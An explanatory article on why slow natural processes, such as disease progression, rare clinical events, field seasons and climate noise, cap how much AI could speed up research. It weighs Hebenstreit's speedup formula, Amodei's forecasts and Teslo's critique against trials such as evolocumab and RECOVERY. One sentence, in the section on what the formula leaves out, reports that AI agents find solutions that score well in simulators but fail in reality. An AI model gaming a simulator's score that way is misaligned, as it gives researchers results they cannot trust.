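# Fixed natural time scales of experiments in clinical medicine, ecology and climate science

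## What makes evidence slow in medicine, ecology and climate science

Experiments in clinical medicine, ecology and climate science often take years, sometimes decades. Their length depends partly on how quickly people plan, fund and carry out the work, and partly on what they are studying. A disease advances at its own pace, a tree adds one ring a year, and a warming trend takes time to stand out from normal variation in the weather. How much sooner would the answers come if researchers, human or artificial, were far more capable than they are today?

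The *fixed wait* is the part of a study's duration that the process under study sets, and which faster thinking or faster work does not shorten. *Compressible time* is the part spent on planning, approval, recruitment, handling, analysis and writing. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction. It divides a biomedical project into nine tasks, from reading the literature through ethics approval to publication, and classes only one, carrying out the experiment, as physical.

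That one task includes most of the fixed wait, but also a good deal of time that could be shortened. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days, when a chemist working by hand would have spent about half a day on each. Such robots reduce handling time but not the time cells take to divide.

### Four natural causes of delay

The most obvious reason evidence is slow is that the process being studied is slow. In Alzheimer's disease, a protein called amyloid builds up in the brain long before memory fails. *Estimating the time course of biomarker changes in Alzheimer's disease* (Raket, Pichet Binette and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it takes 20 to 25 years to go from the first positive amyloid scan to end-stage dementia. The person has no symptoms for the first 7 to 11 years. Shrinkage of the hippocampus, a brain region that memory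 depends on, becomes clearly abnormal only 14 to 16 years after the first positive scan.

These figures come from *cohort studies*, in which researchers follow a group of people over time and record what happens to them without assigning any treatment. Nobody in the two cohorts had been under observation for 25 years. Raket and colleagues instead took shorter stretches of data from some 3,500 people at different stages of the disease and fitted them onto one common timeline. Other cohorts rely on patience. *15 years of longitudinal genetic, clinical, cognitive, imaging, and biochemical measures* describes a study of more than 600 members of families that carry mutations for early Alzheimer's, with follow-up of over 15 years. (*Follow-up* is the time for which researchers observe participants, plots or populations; in an experiment it starts when the intervention begins.)

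A timeline pieced together in this way describes the usual course of a disease. To learn whether a drug changes that course, researchers normally run a *randomised trial*, in which they assign participants by chance to the treatment or to a *control group* that receives a placebo or the usual care. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a large difference at the end suggests that the treatment had an effect. One such trial gives the drug donanemab or a placebo to people who have Alzheimer's changes in the brain but no symptoms yet. The registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*, allows for up to 332 weeks, a little over six years, which is less than a third of the disease's course. The trial began in August 2021, and the copy of the record at AI Analytics lists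 November 2027 as the expected completion date for the main measurements.

Other outcomes happen suddenly but rarely, so researchers have to wait for enough of them to accumulate. *Evolocumab in Patients without a Previous Myocardial Infarction or Stroke* (Bohula, Marston and colleagues, 2025) tested a cholesterol-lowering injection in 12,257 people with diabetes or diseased arteries who had never had a heart attack or stroke. Over a median follow-up of 4.6 years, 336 people on the drug and 443 on placebo had a heart attack or an ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked vessel) or died of coronary heart disease. Across both groups, about 14 in every 1,000 participants had such an event each year. The *hazard ratio*, the rate of an outcome in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group, was 0.75.

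At the same pace, the trial would have recorded about 37 events in one group and 48 in the other after six months. A drug with no effect would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, in more than one trial out of five. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. In a trial like this one, it depends far more on the number of events than on the number of healthy participants. The planners had calculated that 751 events would give them more than 90% power to detect a 23% reduction in risk.

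Bone fractures pose the same problem. Ruxandra Teslo, who works on clinical trial policy, writes in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that late-stage osteoporosis trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years. *Decreased nonvertebral fracture incidence with zoledronate use for >3 years* describes a smaller trial in Auckland that followed each of its 2,000 women for six years.

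In some fields, researchers get a limited number of tries. Teams that drill through the Antarctic ice work in the southern summer, so they get one season a year. In 2023/24 an international project called SWAIS2C tried to recover sediment from beneath the ice, because the layers hold a record of how the West Antarctic Ice Sheet retreated in the past. Technical problems stopped the deep drilling. According to Victoria University of Wellington's *Antarctic frontier project 'tantalisingly close' to vital climate secrets* (2024), the team knew which modifications it needed, "a relatively simple fix", but had to wait for the next season to try them. It returned to the same site in 2024/25. The team recovered a long core a season later from a different site, where it drilled 228 metres below the ice, according to Antarctica New Zealand's *Record-breaking sediment core provides unprecedented evidence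 of West Antarctic Ice Sheet retreat*.

The drillers needed the result of one attempt before they could design the next. This is called *serial dependence*, and when the work is also limited to one season a year, even a small repair can delay it by a year. In breeding experiments, researchers have to wait for two more generations to be born to see what a treatment does to the grandchildren of the treated animals.

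Logistics as well as natural conditions limit the time for fieldwork in Antarctica. South Atlantic News' *Update from Thwaites Glacier* (2026) describes a team that sea ice had kept from its site in 2022. On its second expedition, the team lost its instruments inside the ice and could not drill another hole because the weather was worsening, the hot water for drilling was running short and the ship was due to leave. More equipment and a longer charter might have allowed a second attempt, although they would not have changed the weather.

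The last natural cause is background variation. Animal numbers rise and fall with food, weather and disease, so a real decline can go undetected for years. In *Minimum time required to detect population trends*, White (2017) used simulations and data on 822 vertebrate populations to work out how long a population must be monitored to detect a trend with high statistical power. The average was 15.9 years of continuous monitoring, with a wide spread. In *How long do population level field experiments need to be?*, Cusser, Helms and colleagues examined experiments from the Long-Term Ecological Research network in which ecologists had kept up a treatment for more than ten years. Experiments took longer to reach consistent results where physical conditions varied more.

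Climate scientists have to distinguish a trend from the same kind of noise. The climate fluctuates even without any outside cause, which they call *internal variability*. The best-known example is El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years. A run of warm years may be the start of a trend or the peak of such a fluctuation, and a short record is not enough to tell which.

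If the fluctuations in successive years are independent, the uncertainty of a fitted trend falls with the length of the record raised to the power 1.5, so doubling the record cuts the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.8. Reducing the noise helps less. If researchers could account for half the size of the yearly fluctuations, they would still need 63% of the original record for the same precision. Better thermometers remove measurement errors but not natural fluctuations such as those caused by El Niño. Real fluctuations also tend to persist from one year to the next, which further lengthens the record needed.

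### How researchers test a drug

Medicine has the most formal sequence of experiments of the three fields. *Step 3*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes three phases of testing before a drug is approved for sale in the United States. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people for several months to learn what dose the body tolerates. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and takes from several months to two years. It gathers early evidence on whether the drug works and more evidence on its side effects. Phase 3 tests for a real benefit in 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. The evolocumab and fracture trials were much larger because the outcomes they counted were uncommon. The phases are also serially dependent, since the results of each shape the design of the next.

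How long a trial takes depends heavily on what it measures. A *clinical endpoint* is an outcome that matters directly to the patient, such as death, stroke or fracture. A *surrogate endpoint* is an earlier or easier measurement that researchers use instead because they expect it to predict the treatment's effect on the clinical endpoint. Blood pressure, for example, can be a surrogate for stroke. The evolocumab trial measured both kinds of endpoint. Within 48 weeks, "bad" (LDL) cholesterol was 55% lower on the drug than on placebo in the subgroup whose blood a central laboratory tested, but counting heart attacks and strokes took years. Researchers need separate evidence to show that a surrogate can be trusted.

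### Waits that people and institutions create

Before the first trial of a new drug in people, the developer sends the FDA its animal data, manufacturing details and study plan, and the agency has 30 days to review them. Finding patients takes longer. In Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), Brian O'Dwyer, an executive at the trial contractor IQVIA, gives an enrolment time of 16.3 months for 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. The intervals between trials, when companies decide whether to continue and prepare the next study, grew by three months, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). O'Dwyer reports that clinical development as a whole lengthened from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025. This increase did not come from diseases progressing more slowly, though the mix of drugs under test may have changed.

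The regulator then decides whether to approve the drug. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) notes that the FDA aims to finish a review in ten months, or six for priority cases. Reviews took 829 days longer when a drug failed to win approval in the first round.

Institutional delays can last longer than the experiments. Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) describes the effort to have the FDA formally accept bone mineral density as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis trials. The effort began in 2013, succeeded in December 2025 and required no new trials, because earlier ones had routinely measured bone density.

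Delays in funding are harder to measure. Teslo estimates that a late-stage osteoporosis trial costs between $500 million and $1 billion, and counts only two drug candidates left in late-stage development for the disease. Because fractures accumulate slowly, the trials are long and expensive, which deters investors and delays funding.

### Typical durations

| Field | What takes the time | Duration | Source |
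|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Alzheimer's disease, first positive scan to end stage | 20–25 years | Raket and colleagues |
| Medicine | Phase 3 trial | 1–4 years | FDA |
| Medicine | Late-stage fracture trial, follow-up | 3–5 years | Teslo |
| Medicine | Enrolling patients (2025) | 16.3 months | Applied Clinical Trials |
| Medicine | First human study to US approval (2010–2020) | 8.3 years (median) | Brown and colleagues |
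| Ecology | Monitoring needed to detect a trend in a vertebrate population | 15.9 years (average) | White |
| Climate science | SWAIS2C, first field season to long sediment core | 3 yearly seasons | Antarctica New Zealand |
| Climate science | Thwaites Glacier, first expedition to second | about 4 years | South Atlantic News |

Totals such as the 8.3-year median include both fixed waits and time that could be shortened, and the two are hard to separate. The upper ends of the FDA's ranges for the three phases add up to roughly six or seven years. Yet *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives averages of 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years for the phases and 1.3 years for regulatory review, about ten and a half years in all. The gap probably exists because the FDA describes single studies, while a drug may go through several studies in one phase, with pauses between them.

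The type of disease explains some of the variation. *Pipeline progress and portfolio management of the top 30 pharma companies* found that clinical studies lasted an average of 1.1 years for drugs that treat the sensory organs and 3.9 years for the group that includes cancer drugs. But programmes within a single field differ even more. Smith, Hart and colleagues, in *Accelerating Drug Development*, measured the time from the start of phase 1 to approval for drugs approved between 2020 and 2024. The median was 7.6 years for infectious diseases and 9.2 years for immunology, while the middle half of cancer drugs took between 5.7 and 11.8 years.

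Two cases show how much the share of fixed waiting time can vary. The evolocumab trial enrolled its first patient in June 2019 and published its results in November 2025, and the typical participant was under observation for 4.6 of those six and a half years. The antibiotic oritavancin, a treatment for skin infections, took 223 months to get from the start of clinical development to European authorisation, according to *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*. Very little of that time can have been fixed waiting, because a skin infection usually clears or worsens within weeks. An earlier applicant had withdrawn, and the makers had to adjust the manufacturing process several times. The fastest COVID-19 vaccines took eight months, according to the same analysis.

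## The case that intelligence cannot shorten the wait

Faster work would have helped the makers of oritavancin far more than the team that tested evolocumab. Hebenstreit and colleagues put the reason in a formula:

Total research time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + fixed wait

The acceleration factor is how many times faster researchers or machines get through the compressible work. It has no effect on the fixed wait.

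Hebenstreit and colleagues apply the formula to an invented 36-month project, about the length of a doctorate, with 24 months of cognitive work, such as reading, planning, analysis and writing, and 12 months of physical work in the laboratory. Three of those 12 months are a fixed wait. If AI doubled the speed of everything else, the project would take 19.5 months. For a much more capable AI, they assume that cognitive work goes 100 times faster and physical work other than the wait 25 times faster. The cognitive work then takes about a week and the rest of the laboratory work about 11 days, but the wait still takes three months. The whole project takes 3.6 months, a tenth of the original time, and the wait's share of it rises from 8% to 83%.

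### The ceiling on speedup

Even an infinitely fast team would need three months for that project, so the maximum speedup is a factor of 12 (36 ÷ 3). For any project, the maximum speedup is the total time divided by the fixed wait. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, compares the limits of AI-assisted work to Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing. If N processors can share a fraction p of a job and the rest has to run in sequence, the speedup is 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N), which never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − p). In a research project, 1 − p is the fixed wait's share of the total time.

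The maximum possible speedup is much lower for slow diseases. For example, a ten-year drug programme might spend five years on follow-up and five on all other work.

| Speed of the other work | Total duration | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 years | 1 |
| 2 times faster | 7.5 years | 1.3 |
| 10 times faster | 5.5 years | 1.8 |
| 100 times faster | 5.05 years | 1.98 |
| Instantaneous | 5 years | 2 |

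Speeding up the other work tenfold saves four and a half years. A hundredfold speedup saves only about five months more, and no speedup of that work can make the whole programme more than twice as fast. If 4.6 of the evolocumab trial's six and a half years count as fixed, it could have run at most 1.4 times as fast. For oritavancin, even if a full year of the 223 months had been fixed waiting, the maximum speedup would have been more than 18-fold.

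The gains may stay well below these ceilings, because some delays that could be shortened in principle are hard to shorten in practice. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite average times of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval, and a study in which peer review took 17 weeks although reviewers spent only about six hours on each round. The papers spent most of those 17 weeks waiting in a queue. An AI that wrote better papers would not shorten the queue unless journals also changed how they work.

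AI may also speed up steps that take little of a project's time. Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, doing both 100 times faster saves less than 5% of the total. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), a drug developer and a legal scholar expect testing and approval to limit the speed of drug development once AI can find promising molecules quickly.

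### Where the speedup factors come from

Hebenstreit and colleagues took their factors from a review of work published in the five years up to March 2025. They found 16 publications that reported 20 speedups, eight for cognitive tasks and 12 for physical ones. Most of the values fall into two clusters. The lower one, below 3, includes a 2.2-fold gain in coding speed from GitHub's own report on its programming assistant. The upper one, which starts at about 50 for cognitive tasks and 10 for physical tasks, is the basis for the factors of 100 and 25.

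The evidence for the upper cluster is weak. One system, PaperQA2, wrote Wikipedia-style articles in eight minutes, compared with the 10 to 40 hours that human editors say they spend on an article. One 100-fold figure for laboratory work comes from a doctoral student who reported repeating years of work in a week on an automated platform. A company that sells remote laboratory services supplied a 90-fold figure. One protein-engineering study accounts for three of the 20 values: about 1.5 for what the team achieved, 4.5 for what it thought better planning would allow, and 32.5 for continuous operation in the best case.

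Some of the physical factors measure throughput, the number of experiments finished per day, rather than how long each experiment takes. The chemistry robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days handled 16 samples in parallel. If it ran the batches one after another, each took about four and a half hours, close to the time a chemist would need for a single experiment.

Hebenstreit and colleagues also surveyed eight biomedical researchers who had each led or coordinated a project published in a prominent journal. The projects took 72 months on average, including about 20 months of carrying out experiments. Seven of the eight researchers thought a 25-fold speedup was too high for carrying out experiments. Seven thought a 100-fold speedup was too high for generating hypotheses, and all seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought it was too high for that too. They found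 large speedups more plausible for ethics approval and for preparing manuscripts.

Three of the researchers rated biological and physical time limits as crucial, while two called them minor or insignificant, probably because their projects were so different. One project needed blood samples from 200 people, and another measured an effect three months after an intervention. In a project of average length, a three-month wait would limit the speedup to a factor of 24.

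Eight people are too few to estimate the factors reliably, but the ceiling does not depend on them. If the factors were 10 and 5 instead of 100 and 25, the 36-month project would take 7.2 months, and the ceiling would still be 12. The length of the fixed wait matters more, and in this example it is an assumption. With six fixed months instead of three, the ceiling would fall to 6, and even the higher factors would give a gain of only about 5.6.

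### Chains of experiments

A very large number of AI researchers could run many experiments at once and answer independent questions after a single wait. But when each experiment depends on the result of the one before, they must run in sequence, and the waits add up. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of an AI agent that tries to make a crop more resistant to drought. However good the agent's genetic predictions are, a test under real conditions takes at least one growing season.

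Suppose the breeders have one growing season a year and need five rounds of field tests, each using plants chosen from the previous harvest. The tests would take five years. With a thousand fields, the breeders could compare a thousand varieties in every round or run a thousand breeding programmes side by side, but no programme would finish before the fifth harvest. A chain of experiments takes at least the sum of its fixed waits, and a project with several chains takes at least as long as the slowest one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to make biological discoveries at least ten times as frequent, but even he accepts in *Machines of Loving Grace* that researchers have to repeat experiments some minimum number of times.

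Researchers can sometimes reduce a chain of experiments to a single wait by running every possible sequence at the same time. If each of five experiments has ten possible results, and each result calls for a different next step, this would take 11,111 experiments instead of five. A researcher who could narrow each step down to two plausible results would need only 31. So intelligence saves time here, provided that the experiments are cheap and none physically depends on the one before. Plant breeders, for example, cannot grow the offspring of plants that do not exist yet. Drug developers could in principle test many doses in large trials at once, but they would expose thousands of people to doses that a small safety study might have ruled out.

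Patients are also scarce. Tomašev and colleagues point out that trials depend on volunteers, and that AI could make the shortage worse. If it finds treatments tailored to ever smaller groups of patients, each trial has fewer people to recruit from and takes longer to reach adequate statistical power.

Better judgement can also shorten a chain of experiments by avoiding failures. Only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials succeeds, according to Teslo. A company that tested its candidates one at a time would need ten attempts on average, and if AI raised the success rate to one in two, it would need two. But Teslo distinguishes a trial's chance of success from its speed, and confidence in a drug does not make recruitment faster or bring the outcomes forward. Even a drug that was certain to work would need one full trial to prove it, unless regulators accepted some other evidence.

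### Why safety takes years to establish

Jacob Trefethen, who writes for the OpenAI Foundation about its grants for Alzheimer's research, doubts that AI can do away with long safety studies. In a 2025 episode of the podcast *Hard Drugs*, Dattani and Trefethen go through the development of a drug step by step and ask what AI could speed up. They find obstacles at almost every stage:

- Results in animals often fail to carry over to people.
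- Trials may need thousands of participants and several years to show that a drug works.
- Some harms appear only after long use.
- New kinds of treatment, such as cell therapies, are hard to manufacture cheaply.
- Health systems have to deliver the drug, and patients have to trust it.
- Companies have little financial reason to work on diseases of poor countries.

Strictly speaking, only the trials in people impose a fixed wait. Trefethen thinks the main obstacle in manufacturing, delivery and neglected diseases is a lack of money and ambition, which more intelligence would not supply.

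Trefethen considers safety harder to speed up than proof that a drug works. Many side effects appear within days or weeks, and he expects AI to help a good deal with those, because a well-designed drug could go through a large safety study without keeping thousands of people under observation for years. A drug that people take every day for years is harder to test quickly, because it may accumulate in the body. His example is a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease that causes bleeding in the brain in some people, sometimes only after two years. He argues that a drug strong enough to slow the disease is also strong enough to do damage. People who take it while still healthy will tolerate less risk than people who are already ill.

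Better simulation would remove some of the uncertainty. Saloni Dattani suggests that a computer model of the liver could help predict how drugs interact, since many interactions arise when one drug stops the liver from clearing another. Trefethen still finds it hard to imagine advising an older relative to take a daily preventive drug that nobody had yet taken for five years. His reluctance is partly a judgement about how much proof people should demand, and a simulator with a long record of correct predictions might change it. He calls the question speculative and says that someone he highly respects thought him far too conservative.

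In *AI for Alzheimer's*, Trefethen describes more than $100 million in grants that the foundation was completing in 2026, partly for drugs designed with AI and for new biological markers of the disease. He still does not expect prevention and treatment to arrive "suddenly".

Tomašev and colleagues make the same point about all slow diseases, writing that "AI agents cannot accelerate biological time." They expect treatments for cancer, chronic conditions and neurodegenerative diseases to need years of monitoring for safety and benefit.

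### When AI does the work but the results come later

Some forecasts of AI progress use the automation of science as a milestone, reached when AI can do essentially all the work of human researchers. In a field with slow experiments, AI could reach that milestone years before its research produces any results.

Suppose that AI takes over research in January 2030 and starts the ten-year drug programme described above. If it works 100 times faster than people, it needs only 18 days for the five years of work that can be sped up. The five years of follow-up still last until early 2035. If a second trial of the same length depends on the first, its results arrive in 2040. Most long trials that report in the early 2030s would be ones that people had started in the 2020s, so anyone who looked only at new long-term results in 2031 would see little sign that AI had taken over.

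The fixed wait limits how fast each programme can finish, but not how many results the whole field can produce each year once the first ones arrive. If AI started 100 such programmes a year from 2030, and enough patients and money were available, 100 results a year would arrive from 2035 onwards. A forecast that AI will produce a hundred times as many medical findings per year could therefore be right even if AI can at most double the speed of each programme. A forecast that a particular slow disease will have a proven cure within a year of automation is much harder to defend.

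The interval between the two milestones will also differ by field. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models AI's effect on a research field as depending on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the remaining bottlenecks. In mathematics the bottleneck after automation is small because a computer can check a formal proof soon after an AI has written it, but no comparable check exists for whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years. Tomašev and colleagues note that AI has already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and they expect fields that can verify results by computer to pull ahead.

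### What the formula leaves out

Hebenstreit and colleagues model only the acceleration of today's methods. Because the effects are hard to predict, they leave out two changes that could reduce the fixed wait itself: replacing experiments on animals and cells with computer simulations, and using AI to select experiments so that a project needs fewer of them. They acknowledge that such changes could produce larger gains than the formula allows.

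The main weakness of this case is that a wait is fixed only for a given method of answering a given question. If the ten-year programme could get a reliable answer from one year of follow-up instead of five, it would take six years. If the other work were also ten times faster, it would take a year and a half. However fast the other work became, the maximum speedup over the original programme would be 10 times, up from 2 times with five years of follow-up. A team that already works fast would save far more time by finding a quicker way to measure success than by speeding up its other work further.

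The arithmetic therefore cannot show that the wait will remain, because a shorter method may exist. Researchers have to find out separately for each disease, crop or ecosystem. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that simulation will be a general answer, because simulators leave out details of the real world and AI agents are good at finding solutions that score well in a simulator but fail outside it. They recommend using simulation to choose which experiments to run. Medical records cannot fully replace experiments either, because they show which treatments and outcomes occur together but not whether one caused the other.

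The shorter method also needs data on the slow process. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* argues that much of the data AI would need about cancer does not exist yet and will accumulate only as fast as people age. A model can learn what happens in the tenth year of a treatment only if someone has observed it or if the underlying biology is understood well enough to calculate it. Dattani and Trefethen similarly say that researchers have to check biological markers against later disease and then show that changing the marker helps the patient.

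That does not always require a new wait, as the FDA's acceptance of bone density showed. For treatments that resemble older ones, much of the necessary waiting may already be over.

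## The case that most of the wait can be removed

Dario Amodei and Ruxandra Teslo both think that medicine could move much faster, but they disagree about what slows it down. Amodei thinks trials are slow mainly because most drugs work poorly, so better drugs would get through them quickly. Teslo replies that better drugs would fail less often but still take just as long to test. She wants to remove delays in regulation, recruitment and coordination.

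### Amodei's timetable

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei predicts that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. That period begins once AI is powerful enough to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means a system that does everything a biologist does, including inventing new methods and directing experiments through robots or human assistants, since an AI that only analysed other people's data would achieve far less.

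He starts by estimating that more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year, usually new ways to measure or alter living things. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, and gives three reasons. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have been made years earlier. And successful projects often began as small efforts that nobody expected much from.

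Amodei's main example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. He writes that it had been known since the 1980s and that nobody saw its use for another 25 years. But biologists in the 1980s had only noticed odd repeats in bacterial DNA. In 2007, Rodolphe Barrangou and colleagues showed by experiment that the system protects bacteria from viruses. Researchers therefore needed part of the 25 years to find out what CRISPR does, and cleverer researchers would still have had to do those experiments. The figure of one discovery a year is also Amodei's guess.

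Amodei believes that many of these discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so a large population of AI researchers could pursue hundreds of them in parallel. Because each still needs some minimum of repeated experiments, he is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year, although he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. These views are compatible, even though 1,000 years in ten also averages 100 a year, if the delay comes at the start. Little would emerge in the first year or two, and then many parallel projects would finish together.

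Amodei also expects some limits to loosen with time. Researchers might learn to use cell cultures to answer questions that now require live animals, or help create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy.

Niko McCarty replies in *Levers for Biological Progress* that laboratory work has to become faster before AI can have this effect. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli* without trying it. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket.

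Some of McCarty's examples support Amodei's argument, however. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes at best, while the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* divides every 9.4 minutes. A laboratory that could use *V. natriegens* to copy DNA would roughly halve the wait for cells to multiply. Human cells divide about once a day, and researchers have no such substitute for studying Alzheimer's disease.

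### Whether better drugs make trials faster

Amodei argues that trials are slow in large part because treatments are weak. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need very large studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. Treatments that clearly work get approved faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

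He therefore assumes about a year per drug from start to finish, with many drugs in testing at once and "a few tries" at each problem. Three or four one-year tries fit easily into his 5 to 10 years. If each try needed five years of follow-up, two would take the whole decade. His forecast for slow diseases therefore depends almost entirely on the one-year figure. He makes an exception for the slowest case, acknowledging that scientists might double the human lifespan within the period without yet knowing it.

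The same figure came up when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Amodei in February 2026. Teslo quotes Amodei as saying that trials "will take one year", but in the published transcript he says only that they will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast", and Patel then supposes a year. The misattribution makes little difference to her criticism, since Amodei had already used the figure in his essay.

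She uses osteoporosis to separate a trial's chance of success from its speed. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, and a drug's effect in these rats predicts its effect in people well. Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. But the osteoporosis trials still need three to five years of follow-up.

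Fewer failures shorten the search for a drug that works. For a company that tested drugs one after another, with four years of follow-up for each, the higher success rate would cut the expected wait from 6.9 years to 4.8.

The osteoporosis example does not fully answer Amodei's argument, though, which is about the size of a drug's effect. A drug can be almost certain to work and still have a modest effect. If a drug prevented nearly every fracture, a trial would need far fewer fractures to show that it worked. Teslo notes in a footnote that researchers can stop a trial early when an interim analysis shows an overwhelming benefit, but she does not see that as a general solution. How much time AI saves here depends on how often it finds drugs with very large effects, and neither Amodei nor Teslo offers evidence on that.

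### Trials that validate and trials that teach

Teslo also distinguishes trials by their purpose. Researchers run large phase 3 trials mainly to establish whether a treatment works and is safe enough to approve. They run small early trials mainly to learn how a drug behaves in the human body and how the disease responds, and they use the results to design something better.

The distinction bears on whether the length of trials would stop mattering if AI designed drugs that nearly always worked, making validation a formality. Teslo gives two reasons why trial length still matters. First, every drug would still have to show a benefit on some endpoint, which for a chronic disease can take years. Second, AI is unlikely to become that reliable without many more informative trials, because most of today's systems are trained on data from cells and animals, and better models need human data from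 trials.

Amodei's "few tries" are largely trials of the second kind, so his timetable holds only if they are fast. He hopes that better animal and cell models, or simulations, will make some of them unnecessary. The osteoporosis rat is the kind of model he wants, but researchers know they can trust it only because they have compared its results with those of human trials.

The length of validation trials also affects which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which estimated that bringing a therapy to market one year sooner raises investment by between 7% and 23%. Blood cancers, for which the FDA usually accepts early measurements, attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. If AI makes drug design cheap while trials for slow diseases remain long, Teslo expects investment to flow to diseases with short trials. Investment in ageing, where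 proof of longer life could take decades, would fall further behind.

Amodei has moved some way towards her position. In the interview with Patel, he says he worries that AI will discover drugs faster than the approval system can handle them. He wants to reform the approval process, which he thinks regulators built for "an era of drugs that barely work".

### Where a late-stage trial spends its time

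The evolocumab trial shows how much time faster institutions could save when an outcome is slow to appear. The trial took 77 months from its first patient to publication, and the typical participant was under observation for 55 of them. The other 22 were spent on recruitment before they joined, and on analysis and publication after follow-up ended.

Before a trial can start, hospitals have to open it. *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a reform plan from the US Department of Health and Human Services, cites data in which this took well over 160 days. The National Cancer Institute recommends 90 days. After the trial, the FDA's review has a target of ten months, or six for priority cases.

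The table adds these stages to the evolocumab trial and then shows the timings if institutions were much faster, with hospitals meeting the 90-day target, recruitment and analysis taking half as long, and every drug getting a priority review. The last two columns do the same for a hypothetical trial with a 28-day outcome. This trial takes 16 months to enrol its patients, about the industry average for 2025, and the table includes no time for its analysis.

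| Stage (months) | Evolocumab trial, current pace | Evolocumab trial, faster institutions | 28-day outcome, current pace | 28-day outcome, faster institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the trial at hospitals | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Recruitment and analysis | 22 | 11 | 16 | 8 |
| Follow-up | 55 | 55 | 1 | 1 |
| Regulatory review | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 92 | 75 | 32 | 18 |

These reforms would save 17 months on the slow trial, or 18% of its length, and 14 months on the quick one, or 44%. Teslo's programme and Amodei's therefore suit different diseases. Institutions account for nearly all of the delay when outcomes come quickly, but when outcomes come slowly, only measuring an earlier outcome or testing a treatment with a much larger effect could save much time.

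HHS describes several causes of institutional delay. Hospitals and companies can take from a couple of weeks to several months to agree on a budget. Doctors have little time to refer patients, and narrow entry criteria exclude many potential participants. Companies also cause delays by changing their plans after a trial has begun, and one study HHS cites found that 45% of such changes were at least partly avoidable. HHS recommends standard contracts and broader entry criteria. AI can already draft submissions and match patients to trials, but Teslo doubts that this will shorten trials much unless the rules also change.

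### RECOVERY and the 28-day outcome

In 2020, a British trial called RECOVERY showed how fast institutions can be. On 10 March, its organisers at the University of Oxford drafted the plan for testing COVID-19 treatments, and nine days later they enrolled the first patient. By mid-June they had found a drug that saved lives.

RECOVERY's organisers kept the design simple so that overstretched hospitals could take part. Doctors at 176 hospitals in the National Health Service entered a few details on a website, which randomly assigned each consenting patient to usual care, either alone or with one of several drugs. Staff filled in one short form when the patient left hospital, died or reached 28 days, and national health records supplied further information. Nobody received a placebo, so doctors and patients knew who was on which treatment. This is a much less serious weakness in a trial that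 measures deaths than in one that measures pain. RECOVERY was also a *platform trial*, meaning that the organisers could add or drop drugs without setting up a new study.

One of the first drugs was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades. *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (RECOVERY Collaborative Group, 2021) reported that 22.9% of the 2,104 patients on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 who received usual care alone. After adjusting for age, the death rate was 17% lower on the drug. The benefit was largest among patients on ventilators, of whom 29.3% died with dexamethasone and 41.4% without it. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit and may have done slightly worse.

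The organisers stopped enrolling patients for dexamethasone on 8 June and announced the result on 16 June, 89 days after the first patient joined. The National Health Service adopted the treatment the same day.

Amodei's explanation does not fit this case well. Dexamethasone reduced deaths by 17%, while evolocumab reduced its trial's main outcome by 25%, so the drug with the weaker effect had the much faster trial. About a quarter of RECOVERY's patients died within four weeks, whereas the evolocumab trial had about 14 events per 1,000 people a year, which makes RECOVERY's outcome more than 200 times as frequent over the same length of time. If the Oxford team had run the evolocumab trial, it might have recruited 12,000 people in months, but it would still have had to wait years for enough heart attacks.

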